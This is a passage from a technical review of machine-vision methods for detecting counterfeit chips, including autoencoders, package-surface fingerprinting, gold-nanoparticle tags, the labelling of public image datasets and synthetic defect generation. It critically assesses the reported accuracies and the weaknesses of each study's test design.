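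The result depended heavily on the grid. Accuracy fell to 80% with both 5 by 5 and 23 by 23 blocks. In the published scores, which cover 20 of the 25 chips, four of the ten defective chips passed as genuine at each of these settings. The threshold was the highest score in the genuine group, so no genuine chip could fail at any setting, and the experiment measured misses but not false alarms. Even 25 correct results would be consistent with a sizeable error rate.

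A more serious problem is that the two genuine chip types differed in size and shape from the two defective ones, and the program squeezed them all into images of about 230 by 230 pixels. Ghosh and colleagues also photographed one defective type with a different camera. That type had fewer texture defects than the other, yet the program caught all five of its chips with every grid. The program may have partly detected the camera or the chip type.

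The method also works best under three conditions that a real delivery may not meet: genuine chips from one lot have nearly the same texture, defects differ from one counterfeit to the next, and genuine chips are at least as numerous as counterfeits. A reel containing only chips sanded and recoated by machine would not meet the last two. Ghosh and colleagues suggest adding known genuine chips to each batch to keep the balance, which is sensible but brings back the need for trusted parts.

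### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. Because the list is too short to hold every pixel, the network has to learn patterns common to its training images. If developers train it only on images of genuine chips, it should rebuild images of other genuine chips well and images of unfamiliar surfaces badly. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image is called the reconstruction error.

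Suppose four neighbouring pixels of bare plastic have brightness values of 40, 42, 41 and 43, and the network rebuilds them as 41, 41, 41 and 42. The squared differences are 1, 1, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.75. If a bright scratch raises the last pixel to 90 but the network still rebuilds it with a plastic-like value of 45, that pixel's squared difference is 2,025, and the average rises to about 507.

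The effect is much weaker over a whole photograph. A scratch covering one pixel in 1,000 adds only about 2 to the average error, and ordinary blur around the lettering could add more. Developers can reduce this problem by using the largest error in any small area instead of the average over the image.

Developers usually set the threshold by running the network on genuine chips that were not in the training set. If 98% of those chips have an error below the threshold, developers can expect a false alarm rate of about 2%, provided that later deliveries resemble the sample. This test cannot measure the miss rate because it includes no counterfeits. A counterfeit with the right mould, colour and marking may have as small an error as a genuine part.

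Bhure and colleagues, who had also tried transfer learning, built AutoDetect, an autoencoder for detecting counterfeit chips. They trained it on high-resolution stereo microscope images of genuine chips. Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues (2026) report in *FedEDAuth* that AutoDetect was 83% accurate and did better than the transfer-learning models compared with it.

That comparison favours learning from genuine parts, but 83% is hard to interpret without the separate error rates. In a test with equal numbers of genuine and counterfeit chips, the system could have got 17% of each wrong, or missed 34% of the counterfeits and raised no false alarms. The figure is unrelated to IC-ChipNet's similar 83.69%, which concerns manufacturers' names rather than counterfeits.

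An autoencoder can also fail by reproducing too little detail or too much. Reza and Crandall tried one as a baseline for recognising manufacturers, and it scored 19.84%. It reproduced the general appearance of a chip but lost the fine details needed to spot a slightly wrong logo. A network with more capacity keeps more detail, but it may then reproduce a scratch as faithfully as the plastic around it, leaving little reconstruction error to detect.

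### Vision-language models

Vision-language models accept images and text and answer in words. An inspector could show such a model images of a genuine chip and a suspect one and ask what differs. The answer would be easier to check than a reconstruction error because it would name a feature, such as the logo or a lead. *AD-Copilot* (2026), for instance, describes a factory inspection assistant that looks for anomalies by comparing images.

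The gain from a reference image can be small. In *Triad* (2025), a model for inspecting industrial products, the version designed to work without a reference scored 85.0%, and the version designed to use one normal image scored 87.8%. Adding a description of how the product is made raised the scores to 87.5% and 88.3%, so the description helped the first version almost as much as a reference image would have. These tests covered general manufacturing defects. A reference should matter more for a remarked chip, whose fault may be visible only beside a genuine part.

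General-purpose models can miss faults that look obvious once pointed out. *Towards Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, described a circuit board as intact although one of its lights was bent. A model specialised in detecting anomalies found the fault. Much stronger general models have appeared since, so the example is weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

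Developers who apply these models to semiconductors mostly work on other problems, such as defects on silicon wafers. *SemiFA* (2026), which describes a system for writing failure reports, identifies the lack of specialised training data as the main obstacle in industry. *WaferSAGE* (2026) notes that most reasoning systems for inspection target generic defects. None of these five studies measured a miss rate on counterfeit chips. A laboratory that already has confirmed fakes and matching genuine parts could do so fairly cheaply.

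### Fingerprints in the moulding

All the methods so far check whether a chip looks normal for its type or maker. In another approach, the manufacturer photographs every package before sale, a step called enrolment, and the buyer later compares the delivered package with that record to check whether it is the same individual chip.

Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb (2020) showed in *COUNTERFOIL* that the plastic of an ordinary package has enough natural variation to identify a chip, much as a fingerprint identifies a person. To make a package, a factory presses hot epoxy into a mould around the silicon. The epoxy contains mineral grains 20 to 100 micrometres across, which settle in a different arrangement each time. Residue also builds up in the mould and changes its surface.

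At enrolment, the factory attaches a small machine-readable label with a serial number and photographs the area next to it. A program finds about 4,000 distinctive points in a square 2 millimetres wide and records their positions and appearance. The factory digitally signs the record, so anyone can check that it is unaltered, and stores it in a database.

The buyer's program reads the label, fetches the record, checks the signature and finds points in a new photograph. It calculates how the camera's position has changed and where each recorded point should now appear. A point counts as a match if it looks clearly more like its best candidate than its second best and lies within two pixels of the expected place. The program accepts the chip if the number of matches exceeds a threshold.

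The main test used 92 memory chips of two types and two models of camera, costing $40 and $390. The buyer's camera was always a different unit from the factory's. COUNTERFOIL separated enrolled chips from chips made in other moulds without error. Chips from the same mould were harder to tell apart. In the worst combination of chip and camera, a threshold that accepted 90% of the enrolled chips also accepted 10% of other chips from the same mould. That case assumes a counterfeiter with access to the factory's own mould, which few would have.

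Dhanuskodi and colleagues also estimate a 5.6 × 10⁻³⁶ chance that two packages from different moulds would match by accident. They assume that each point has a one in 1,000 chance of a false match, independently of the others, and that 48 matches are enough for acceptance. The independence assumption is doubtful, because a single shared feature could produce many matches together. The absence of errors among the 92 chips is better evidence, but it can't support a probability nearly as small.

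Dhanuskodi and colleagues tested the durability of the fingerprints by putting chips in a rock tumbler with coarse silicon carbide grit for up to an hour. Most chips still had enough matches to pass a threshold that rejects 95% of other chips from the same mould. An hour at 170 °C and moderate changes in the brightness of the light made no difference, but a 20% change in magnification reduced the number of matches.

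The type of package mattered more. In a smaller test with five chips of each of ten further types, Dhanuskodi and colleagues counted the average number of matches:

| Package | Area photographed (mm²) | Matches, same chip | Matches, different chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-pin ceramic | 2 | 358 | 3.9 |
| 8-pin plastic (MSOP) | 2 | 344 | 4.0 |
| 100-pin plastic (TQFP) | 2 | 281 | 4.7 |
| 8-pin plastic (SOIC) | 0.454 | 59 | 3.8 |
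| 8-pad plastic (USON) | 0.201 | 12 | 2.1 |
| 20-ball wafer-level package | 0.315 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Metal can (TO-39) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The method fails on the last two types because their shiny surfaces offer few points that a camera can find twice. It may also fail on the smallest plastic packages, which have little unmarked surface to photograph. This matters because many modern chips come in very small packages.

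Verification takes about 150 milliseconds, which is fast enough for an assembly machine that spends most of a second on each component but too slow for the much faster lines that use Cybord's software. Dhanuskodi and colleagues estimate that it would cost less than one cent per chip in large-scale use. They attached their labels by hand but suggest that a factory could label whole reels instead.

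### Newer ways to read the surface

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Chip-Surface Based Visual Authentication for Integrated Circuits*, try to get more information from the same surface by filming the chip for three or four seconds with a phone or tablet while a lamp moves towards it. Tiny facets in the plastic flash at certain angles, and their positions form the fingerprint. The program takes ten frames from each of two videos, compares all 100 pairs and keeps the score of the best match. If a quarter or more of the pairs have no flashes in common, it sets the score to zero, which removes most accidental matches.

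Liu and colleagues developed the method on eight memory chips and then filmed 36 of another type. They report an equal error rate of 0.0008, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects correct chips as often as it accepts wrong ones. But the scores for correct and wrong chips did not overlap in their data, so the figure comes from curves fitted to the scores. Another standard curve gave 0.000003 for the same data, more than 250 times lower. Eight or 36 chips are too few to show which figure is more accurate.

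*Polarization-Resolved Device Fingerprinting* (Khalilian, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) uses polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. How reflection changes polarisation depends on the surface's roughness and material, so two markings that look equally bright can still reflect light with different polarisation. The researchers measured the polarisation of light from chip markings and calculated what a compact two-channel reader would detect. In this simulation, the equal error rate fell from 3.1% with brightness alone to 0.5%.

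Khalilian and colleagues report that a simple program using only coarse features of the images, not the fine surface pattern, also identified the enrolled chips almost perfectly. High accuracy on a small group of known chips therefore does not prove that a system has found a fingerprint. They photographed each chip in only one session, so they have not yet shown that the pattern can be recovered weeks later, after someone has removed the chip and put it back under the reader, which is how any buyer would use the method.

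### Gold particles added to the chip

*SoK* (2024), an analysis of anti-counterfeiting systems, distinguishes fingerprints already present in a material from patterns that a manufacturer adds. COUNTERFOIL uses the first kind. RAPTOR, from Purdue University, reads an added random pattern of gold nanoparticles on the chip. The pattern is very hard to copy and shows up brightly under a dark-field microscope, which collects only scattered light.

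Wilson, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses*, designed RAPTOR to tell deliberate tampering from ordinary ageing. Heat, humidity and abrasion can move or remove particles on a genuine chip, so requiring a perfect match would reject many good parts. RAPTOR selects the 56 largest particles and calculates the 1,540 distances between pairs of them. Shifting or turning the whole pattern leaves these distances unchanged. A neural network then compares the distances and particle sizes before and after possible tampering, giving more weight to the particles most useful for the comparison.

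SPIE's *AI-powered optical detection to thwart counterfeit chips* (2024) reports that the RAPTOR researchers expanded their microscope images into a set of 10,000, simulating both natural changes and tampering. RAPTOR was right in 97.6% of cases under the worst conditions, which included abrasion, heat and tearing. Its accuracy was 6.4% higher than that of the best older distance measure and about 40% higher than that of the weakest. Checking one pattern takes 80 milliseconds.

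The comparison with older measures is useful because all of them were tested on the same simulated damage. The 97.6% figure is less informative about real use, where damage may differ from the simulation. It also doesn't measure performance on counterfeit chips from the market, because those have no gold pattern to compare.

### What an enrolment record can establish

Enrolment can catch counterfeits that look perfect, such as overproduced chips, because a surplus chip has no record of its own if the manufacturer controls the records. COUNTERFOIL assumes that the packaging factory is trustworthy. If the factory that makes the surplus also holds the signing key, it can enrol those chips too.

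COUNTERFOIL would have difficulty detecting recycled chips. A used chip with an intact surface would still match its factory record, since it is the same package and the rock-tumbler test suggests that ordinary wear would not hide its identity. To detect previous use, the system would need a record that the chip had already been installed, but the verification step only reads the database. Buyers would still need to inspect chips for bent leads and old solder, which would remain better evidence of recycling.

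Enrolment also cannot help with the many chips already in circulation, because nobody recorded their surfaces when they were new. Most of the parts reported to ERAI in 2025 were obsolete, so manufacturers will not be making new ones to enrol. A test laboratory could enrol an old part after examining it, which would let a customer confirm that the chips delivered are the ones the laboratory tested. But the laboratory would first have to establish by other means that the part was genuine, because the record would not cover its history before the test.

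## Where the training images and their labels come from

Training photographs also tend to come without a record of where the chip came from. A label of "genuine" or "counterfeit" depends on that origin, which a photograph alone rarely proves. Someone who has the chip must establish the label by other means and then be free to publish the photograph, and few counterfeit chips meet both conditions.

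### Why confirmed counterfeits are scarce

Test laboratories handle many counterfeits, but most are not free to publish images of their customers' chips, as Ghosh and colleagues note in *MaGNIFIES*. Companies also tend to hide cases that involve their own name, for fear of bad publicity. Lodge and colleagues also cite competition and regulation as reasons for keeping images private.

Universities are keener to publish, but according to the University of Florida's *Counterfeit Detection & Avoidance*, academic researchers generally lack counterfeit samples, advanced equipment and inspection experience, while the test laboratories that have all three lack the time and motivation to collect data exhaustively. Customers pay laboratories to judge whether a delivery is genuine, which doesn't require a careful photograph of every defect.

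Inspectors usually examine a small sample and judge the whole shipment by it. A reel of 2,000 fakes may therefore yield photographs of only a few dozen chips, probably all with the same fault.

Confidentiality does not have to prevent sharing. ERAI lets anyone who reports a suspect part remove the supplier's and customer's names from the test report, and it never publishes who submitted the report. But counterfeits change quickly, so a public image collection would need constant additions. Akhoundov found that 81% of the parts reported in 2025 had never been reported before, and about 10% carried brands that were not previously in ERAI's records.

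Confirming a counterfeit is also difficult. If a part fails an electrical test but shows no other sign of counterfeiting, ERAI can classify it only as nonconforming, because genuine parts fail too. Opening the package can show who made the chip inside, but it destroys the package, and SparkFun's first attempt gave a misleading result. A buyer who can return a cheap reel has little reason to open the parts.

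### What the public collections contain

Most public photographs of chips come from research on circuit boards. *FICS-PCB*, by Lu, Mehta and colleagues, describes one such collection. Researchers at the University of Florida bought boards online or removed them from devices such as hard drives and audio amplifiers. They took 9,912 images of 31 boards, nearly all through a microscope, at three brightness levels and three magnifications. The labels give each component's position and type, any text on it, and whether it has a logo.

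The collection has 77,347 component labels, but only 3,243, about 4%, are for chips. Many labels describe the same component under different conditions, and *FPIC* (Jessurun, Dizon-Paradis and colleagues, 2022) reports only 6,865 unique labels. If chips make up 4% of those as well, the collection shows fewer than 300 different chips.

FPIC, a later collection from the same university, has 261 images of 93 boards and more than 71,000 labels. It gives the exact outlines of many components and the manufacturer behind each logo. Two rounds of manual checks and a program that looked for duplicates and overlaps make the labels more reliable. The labels cover what each component is and what is printed on it, but they don't record whether it is genuine. Ghosh and colleagues found very few defects in either Florida collection, and none of those defects were labeled.

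An older collection, TU Wien's *PCB DSLR Dataset*, has 748 photographs of 165 boards from a recycling facility, with 2,048 different chips. These chips, like many in the Florida collections, had already been used, so cropped pictures of them are poor examples of what a new chip should look like.

The main public source of images of counterfeit chips is a repository that the University of Florida set up at counterfeit-ic.org. Asadizanjani and colleagues organised it like an inspection, with products at the top, then samples of each product, then individual chips with their defects and photographs. Only verified experts may add or edit entries, and an administrator must approve each change. Visitors can look up how often a defect occurs in a product and which defects tend to occur together.

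According to Circuits Assembly's *Researchers Develop Counterfeit Parts Image Database*, the repository launched with only optical images taken by the Florida team, although registered users could add their own. The university now says it has contributed defect images from "hundreds of chips". Its cybersecurity institute, FICS Research, also offers two galleries, *IDT IC Defects* and *Fairchild IC Defects*, for download under the heading "Counterfeit IC". Each is named after a chip manufacturer. The download pages don't explain how anyone confirmed that the chips were counterfeit.

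| Collection | Images | What the labels record | Counterfeits identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICS-PCB | 9,912, of 31 boards | Component type, text, presence of a logo | No |
| FPIC | 261, of 93 boards | Component outline, text, logo | No |
| PCB-DSLR | 748, of 165 boards | Chip position, some text | No |
| IC-ChipNet | 6,387, of single chips | Manufacturer named by the marking | No |
| Counterfeit IC repository | Defects from hundreds of chips | Expert's verdict and defects found | Yes, by expert inspection |

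The repository is the only collection in the table that identifies counterfeits, and its labels are inspectors' verdicts. These are probably good enough for badly sanded chips. But a model trained on them will tend to miss the counterfeits that inspectors miss, and a test with the same labels would not reveal those errors.

### How the IC-ChipNet images became "authentic"

Reza and Crandall built the IC-ChipNet collection because they could not get enough images of counterfeits. They knew of only one public set, the Florida repository, and considered it too small. As a substitute for detecting counterfeits, they used the task of recognising manufacturers, which had plenty of data.

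The images came from a manual search of retailer, manufacturer and wholesaler websites, including eBay, Amazon and digchip. The search produced more than 10,000 pictures, some of which had watermarks or showed several chips. Each chip's four corners were marked, and the area between them was cut out and straightened into a rectangle. Removing duplicates left 6,387 images, about 40 to 650 for each manufacturer.

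Reza and Crandall state that they did not restrict themselves to separating legitimate chips from counterfeits. The chip's marking was a reasonable source of labels for their broader task, and a few fakes with convincing logos would have done little harm.

Lodge and colleagues used the same images for a different purpose in 2026. They altered 3,000 of them to imitate wear and tampering and labelled these counterfeit. They left the other 3,387 unaltered and labelled them authentic. Both teams had only pictures from the web, so neither could check whether a chip was genuine by testing it, opening it or tracing its origin.

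If someone re-marks a cheap amplifier as a Texas Instruments part and lists it on eBay, the false logo would give its picture the wrong manufacturer label in IC-ChipNet. If the picture was among the unaltered images in 2026, it would also be wrongly labelled "authentic". The table shows how three kinds of chip would be labelled.

| The chip in the picture | IC-ChipNet label | 2026 label if unaltered | 2026 label if altered |
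|---|---|---|---|
| New, genuine Texas Instruments chip | Texas Instruments: right | Authentic: right | Counterfeit: wrong |
| Another maker's chip, remarked as Texas Instruments | Texas Instruments: wrong | Authentic: wrong | Counterfeit: right by accident |
| Used Texas Instruments chip sold as new | Texas Instruments: right | Authentic: wrong | Counterfeit: right by accident |

The example is realistic, since Mehraban and colleagues cite buyers who reported getting fake TL074 amplifiers from eBay and other sites. Nobody knows how many counterfeits the collection contains. If 1% of the unaltered pictures showed counterfeits, 34 images would be mislabeled, and at 5% about 170 would be. A listing's picture may not show the part on sale, so buying the chip now might not settle whether the pictured one was genuine.

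A network can often tolerate a few per cent of wrong labels in training, but worn chips may be a bigger problem. Some of the unaltered pictures probably show real scratches, since sites like eBay also sell used parts. Training on these pictures would teach the network to classify chips with real scratches as authentic and chips with artificial scratches as counterfeit.

The labels cause a separate problem in testing, because Lodge and colleagues labeled their test set, 15% of the images, in the same way. If their model passed a real counterfeit among the unaltered images, that would count as a correct answer. The test can therefore measure how well the model separates altered images from unaltered ones, but not how often it misses real counterfeits.

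### What a trustworthy label would need

The best starting point for genuine chips is a purchase record that leads back to the manufacturer. A laboratory could buy parts directly or through an authorised distributor, photograph them on arrival, and keep the invoice and lot code with the images. Lodge and colleagues say that certified test laboratories already maintain libraries of authentic components, and propose using these as a reference for checking the participants in shared training. Photographs of the same parts would also make a much better authentic class than pictures from shopping sites. A vendor's reputation is not enough, since the fake amplifiers at Oklahoma State University came from a reputable vendor.

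Electrical tests add evidence that doesn't depend on appearance. Mehraban and colleagues measured the idle supply current of 21 amplifiers, 13 genuine and eight counterfeit. The genuine chips drew an average of 1.89 milliamperes per amplifier and the counterfeits 0.42. The gap was far wider than the variation within either group, so a limit of 0.63 milliamperes seemed safe. But when students used the test in class, some counterfeits passed and then failed in a working circuit, probably because they came from different batches. Those chips would have been labeled genuine if current were the only test.

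In the same study, the counterfeits' maximum output voltage was within the specification, so measuring it could not identify them, but their bandwidth was far too low. In a separate test of chips on student circuit boards, the counterfeits had a gain-bandwidth product of 320 kilohertz, compared with 5.2 megahertz for a genuine part. Gain-bandwidth product is a measure of how well an amplifier handles high frequencies.

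Opening some of the chips can show whether the silicon matches the marking. Because opening damages the package, a laboratory would have to photograph the chips first, open a random sample, and infer the labels of the rest. The sample needs to be fairly large if the reel may contain both genuine and counterfeit chips. If 10% of a large reel is counterfeit, five randomly chosen chips have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of all being genuine, and it takes 29 chips to bring that chance below 5%. Opening also reveals little about recycled or overproduced parts, because their silicon is genuine, so the purchase history matters more for them.

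The record should also include the camera settings. Lu and colleagues trained five programs to tell capacitors from resistors in microscope images at one brightness, then tested them on brighter images. Accuracy fell by about 5% for the least affected program and about 60% for the worst. If a laboratory photographed its genuine chips under one lamp and its counterfeits under another, a network could learn to classify them by the lighting. FPIC comes with the camera model, the image scale and a photograph of a standard colour chart, which lets users correct colours between sessions. Colour correction won't remove every difference, so it would be safer to photograph genuine and counterfeit chips in the same sessions.

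A collection also needs a way to mark uncertain labels. The FPIC team left a component's type blank when no code printed beside it identified the type, because several kinds of component look nearly alike. Counterfeit collections could use an "unconfirmed" label in the same way. For confirmed counterfeits, they could record the type of counterfeit and the evidence for it. A developer could then train on all the suspect parts but test only on those with strong evidence.

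### Efforts in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has produced some useful data, but no large public set of confirmed counterfeits. *Dataset IC type DIP* (Fushshilat, Rizal and Cahyadi, 2025) contains 2,016 images of chips in dual in-line packages, which have two parallel rows of pins. Its ten classes are part numbers, including the 555 timer and the 741 amplifier. The images could help a program check whether a part looks like the type it should be, but the classes do not separate genuine chips from counterfeits.

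The Oklahoma study comes closer to a trustworthy set because it combines photographs of the packages with electrical measurements and microscope inspection of the logos. Its eight counterfeits carried four date codes and logos from three apparent manufacturers, so they are more varied than chips from a single bad reel. But eight chips of one type are far too few to train a network, and too few to estimate its miss rate precisely. Other laboratories could repeat the work with little effort whenever they find a bad batch.

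The Florida board collection has apparently not grown as planned. Jessurun and colleagues promised regular updates, but the download page, FICS Research's *FICS PCB Image Collection (FPIC)*, still lists the original 261 images of 93 boards. Cybord's collection of billions of component images is growing much faster, but it belongs to a company and contains few confirmed counterfeits.

Lodge and colleagues propose federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own images. This could get around the ban on publishing images of customers' parts. But each participant would still have to label its images correctly, and outsiders would find it harder to check the labels because they could not see the images.

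ERAI's reports may be a more practical starting point, because most of the work of finding and testing the parts is already done. If reporters had supplied ten package photographs for each of the about 515 suspect counterfeits reported in 2025, along with the test results and permission to publish, a public collection would have gained more than 5,000 images.

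## Synthetic wear, overlays and generated defects

Until such a collection exists, developers who want thousands of training images have to make most of them, which they call data augmentation. They can vary a photograph, for instance by rotating or darkening it, or draw a defect, such as a scratch, over a picture of an undamaged part. They can also produce whole images with generative models. Each method depends on a different assumption about whether the new image's label is still correct.

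### Varying the photograph

Rotating a photograph of a genuine chip by 20 degrees changes the image but not its correct label, so developers can add altered copies of photographs to the training set. These copies train the network to ignore differences in position, light and focus, which is useful because a distributor's camera will rarely match the laboratory's.

Fushshilat, Rizal and Cahyadi (2026), in *Optimizing Data Pipeline for Deep Learning Classification of Used Integrated Circuit Components*, trained a network in this way to classify used chips into ten types. Their collection of 2,016 photographs, described earlier, has 155 of the rarest type and 338 of the most common. They rotated the training images up to 20 degrees, flipped them horizontally, and changed brightness and contrast by up to 20%, producing 2,028 images of each type. They set the validation and test photographs aside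 first. Otherwise, copies of one photograph could have ended up in both the training and test sets, and the network could have scored well by memorising them. Their best network classified 98.11% of the test chips correctly.

Altering a training image can make its label wrong. A horizontal flip turns the marking into mirror writing, which no genuine chip has. This evidently did no great harm in sorting used chips, but a classifier meant to detect faulty lettering would be trained on thousands of faulty markings labelled genuine. Blur that imitates poor focus can erase a faint scratch, leaving the label "scratched" on an image with no visible scratch. Barely visible changes can also reduce accuracy. When Fushshilat and colleagues compressed their images, accuracy fell by 8 to 9%, even though they kept a standard measure of similarity to the original at 0.95 or higher, where 1 means identical.

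Varying a photograph also adds no new defects. *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026) points out that geometric changes only show existing defects from other viewpoints. Rotating a photograph of a scratched chip, for example, produces more images of the same scratch.

### Drawing defects and generating images

A developer who trains a network on drawn defects assumes that they resemble real ones in the features the network uses, and that no other feature shows they are synthetic. The simplest drawing programs may not meet these assumptions. CutPaste copies a patch of an image and pastes it elsewhere in the image. DRAEM fills random cloud-shaped areas with textures from unrelated pictures. According to *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images* (2025), the pasted patches have unnatural edges and the borrowed textures don't match the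 patterns of industrial defects, so a network trained on them may not learn the subtle traits of real damage.

Generating whole images requires a model trained on examples of such images. A common type is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks that improve by training against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. After training, the generator alone can produce any number of images. Diffusion models, a newer type, start from random noise and remove it in small steps until an image appears.

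Here the developer assumes that the examples cover the range of real parts and defects, and that each generated image is labelled correctly. A GAN trained on one kind of scratch will mostly produce more of that kind. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann, 2026) compares generated images with images rendered from a three-dimensional model of the scene. Rendered images come with exact labels but contain only the variation that somebody thought to include. Generated images can look more natural, but they may contain invented details, and the exact outline of a generated defect is uncertain.

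### How MaGNIFIES makes a scratched component

MaGNIFIES combines drawing and generation. Ghosh and colleagues took 200 resistor images and 200 capacitor images from the University of Florida's collection of circuit boards. For each image they made a label map by hand, a picture of the same size in which each pixel's colour indicates what it shows, such as the body, the marking or a pin. Software then superimposed random scratches on copies of the images and added them to the maps in a separate colour, so that every component had a clean version and a scratched version, each with its own map.

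Next they trained pix2pix, a GAN that learns to translate one kind of picture into another, on these pairs. Given a new label map, pix2pix fills in the body and scratch areas with realistic-looking plastic and scratches. A user can therefore choose where the scratch goes, or change the colour of a body and the shape of its pins. The drawback is that somebody has to supply a separate map for every image.

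A second GAN, StyleGAN, removed most of this work. Ghosh and colleagues trained it on the maps alone, separately for scratched and unscratched components. It turns 512 random numbers into a new map, with any scratch in a different place and shape. Small faults in the maps matter little because the maps consist of flat areas of colour. Pix2pix then turned the new maps into 10,000 images of each class for each component, all 256 pixels square.

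In one demonstration, a pix2pix model trained only on images of resistors and capacitors generated a passable image of a chip from the chip's label map. This worked because the components have similar textures. But the map supplied the layout and lettering, so the model had not learned what that chip should look like.

To test whether the images were useful, Ghosh and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to separate scratched from unscratched components. The table gives its accuracy for selected training sets. ProGAN is a predecessor of StyleGAN. Where a row names only one of the two, that model generated component images directly, without maps.

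| Training images in each class | Capacitors | Resistors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 originals | 93.75% | 97% |
| 200 from MaGNIFIES | 83.25% | 89.75% |
| 1,000 from MaGNIFIES | 99.75% | 95.99% |
| 10,000 from MaGNIFIES | 99% | 98.5% |
| 10,000 from StyleGAN alone | 100% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 from ProGAN alone | 100% | 99.75% |
| 400 blurred copies | 95.74% | 94.49% |
| 400 copies with added noise | 69.99% | 85.25% |

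With equal numbers of images, training on the MaGNIFIES pictures gave worse results than training on the originals. Training on fifty times as many MaGNIFIES pictures gave better results, although they all derived from the same 200 photographs of each component. Part of the gain may come from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues state that the network went through its training set 20 times in batches of 32, with a fifth of the images held back for validation. That makes about 200 weight updates with 200 images per class, and 10,000 updates with 10,000 images per class. If every run used the same settings, the network trained on the originals may have stopped too early.

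The plain GANs scored higher than MaGNIFIES at nearly every size. Ghosh and colleagues treat the difference as a trade-off for control, because a plain GAN can only produce more of the defects in its training images, while a user of MaGNIFIES can draw new ones into the maps. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment used only scratches, so it didn't test this advantage. The network did clearly better than programs using the hand-built texture codes described earlier, none of which exceeded 74%.

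The more serious limitation is that the test set, which Ghosh and colleagues call "Real Test", consists of real photographs with artificial scratches. They took another 200 images of each component and superimposed scratches on copies of them, as they had for training. (One table gives the size as 20 images, but accuracies in steps of a quarter of a percentage point fit the 400 images in the text.) The row for the originals involves the same drawn scratches. The experiment shows that a GAN can reproduce a drawn scratch well enough for a network to recognise other drawn scratches, but it provides no evidence about marks left by tweezers, a test socket or years on a circuit board.

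Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they had low-resolution images, one type of defect and no original counterfeits. Some of the same researchers later got a more convincing result on a different task. In *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used StyleGAN and a high-resolution version of pix2pix to generate electron-microscope images of the layers inside a chip. A network trained on 5,000 of these images outlined the circuits in real images better than one trained on 350 real images.

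That comparison slightly favours the synthetic images, because the generators were trained on 505 real ones. The task also suits the method. Circuit lines repeat so often that a few hundred images show most of what the network needs to recognise, and the task does not involve detecting counterfeits.

### A counterfeit class made of overlays

Lodge and colleagues made their counterfeit class by altering 3,000 of the 6,387 IC-ChipNet images. They used more than ten overlay patterns meant to imitate recycled, remarked, cloned and black-topped chips (black-topping hides the old marking under a fresh coat of black material). The patterns include light and moderate scratches, smudges, fingerprints, rough textures and gentle fading, sometimes in combination. They kept the patterns faint so that the images would suggest tampering rather than gross damage, and also varied the light, contrast, noise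 and surface texture.

All the images are 64 by 64 pixels, the size at which IC-ChipNet lost most surface detail. On a package 10 millimetres wide, one pixel covers about 0.16 millimetres, so a line drawn one pixel wide represents a groove about eight times as wide as the 20-micrometre scratch in the earlier example. Lodge and colleagues consider this resolution enough to show the relevant visual cues, which may well be true of their overlays.

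They divided the collection into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, which puts about 450 altered images in the test set. They do not report reserving any overlay patterns for the test, so the same patterns probably occur in all three parts. If there were 12 patterns, used equally often and one to an image, each would appear in about 175 training images, and the network could score well on the test by learning to recognise those 12 patterns.

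A model could also use by-products of the editing to classify images. If only the altered images received extra noise and changes in contrast, unusual noise might be enough to identify the class. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of synthetic data for inspection, describes the general risk that artificial defects create shortcuts that do not correspond to the defects met in use.

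The 94.17% accuracy that Lodge and colleagues report therefore measures how well their model recognises the overlays. Reserving a few overlay patterns for the test set would show whether the model has learned to recognise scratches in general or only the drawings it was trained on. Another inexpensive test would be to run the model on new chips from an authorised distributor that have picked up ordinary handling marks. If it flagged most of them as counterfeit, it would be detecting wear rather than counterfeiting.

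### What an overlay can represent

Overlays suit some signs of counterfeiting better than others. The table lists the main signs for a photograph of the top of a package.

| Sign | What an overlay can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scratches | Thin light or dark lines | Depth, and highlights that move with the lamp |
| Smudges and fingerprints | Soft patches of a different shade | Differences in gloss |
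| Faded marking | Less contrast between marking and plastic | The cause, such as age, cleaning or a weak original print |
| Sanding or recoating | A change in grain | Gloss, and changes to the moulded dimples |
| Wrong font, logo or date code | Nothing, since the original marking remains | The whole defect |
| Clean clone | Nothing, since there is no damage to draw | The whole difference |
| Honest wear on a genuine part | The same marks as on a recycled part | The history that makes the part genuine |

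A scratch is a groove, so its bright and shadowed sides change places when the lamp moves. A flat overlay looks the same wherever the lamp is, because it contains no information about the surface's height, the direction each point faces, or roughness. *Improving generalization with synthetic training data for deep learning based quality inspection* (2022) uses a separate map for each of these properties to render scratches on a three-dimensional model.

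The wrong light can also hide a real scratch. Krassnig and Gruber (2025), in *ISP-AD*, studied screen-printed decorative parts for cars and needed three kinds of illumination to show all the defects. Most scratches in the transparent top layer were visible under only one of them. Training a network on overlays that are always visible doesn't prepare it for this problem or show its developers that their lamp may be hiding real scratches.

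Real defects also tend to occur together, often because they share a cause. A chip pulled from an old board may have a scraped body, deformed leads and traces of solder. A remarked chip may have a resurfaced top, lettering in the wrong style and a date code that the maker never used. Such combinations make an inspector more confident that a chip is counterfeit. A network trained on randomly placed overlays can't learn which signs belong together, and may give a lone smudge as much weight as several related signs.

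Wrong markings are the largest gap, because so many counterfeits are remarked. An overlay does not change the lettering underneath, so nearly every "counterfeit" in such a training set keeps the marking from the original photograph. Fushshilat and colleagues note that the 7404 and 7408 logic chips have the same package, size and pins, and only the printed code distinguishes them. On used chips the code is often faded or scratched. An overlay can imitate the fading, but a network trained on it will not learn which code would be wrong.

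MaGNIFIES can generate altered markings because the user controls the lettering in the label map. The published examples contain random marks. Checking a date code requires production records, however many such examples are available.

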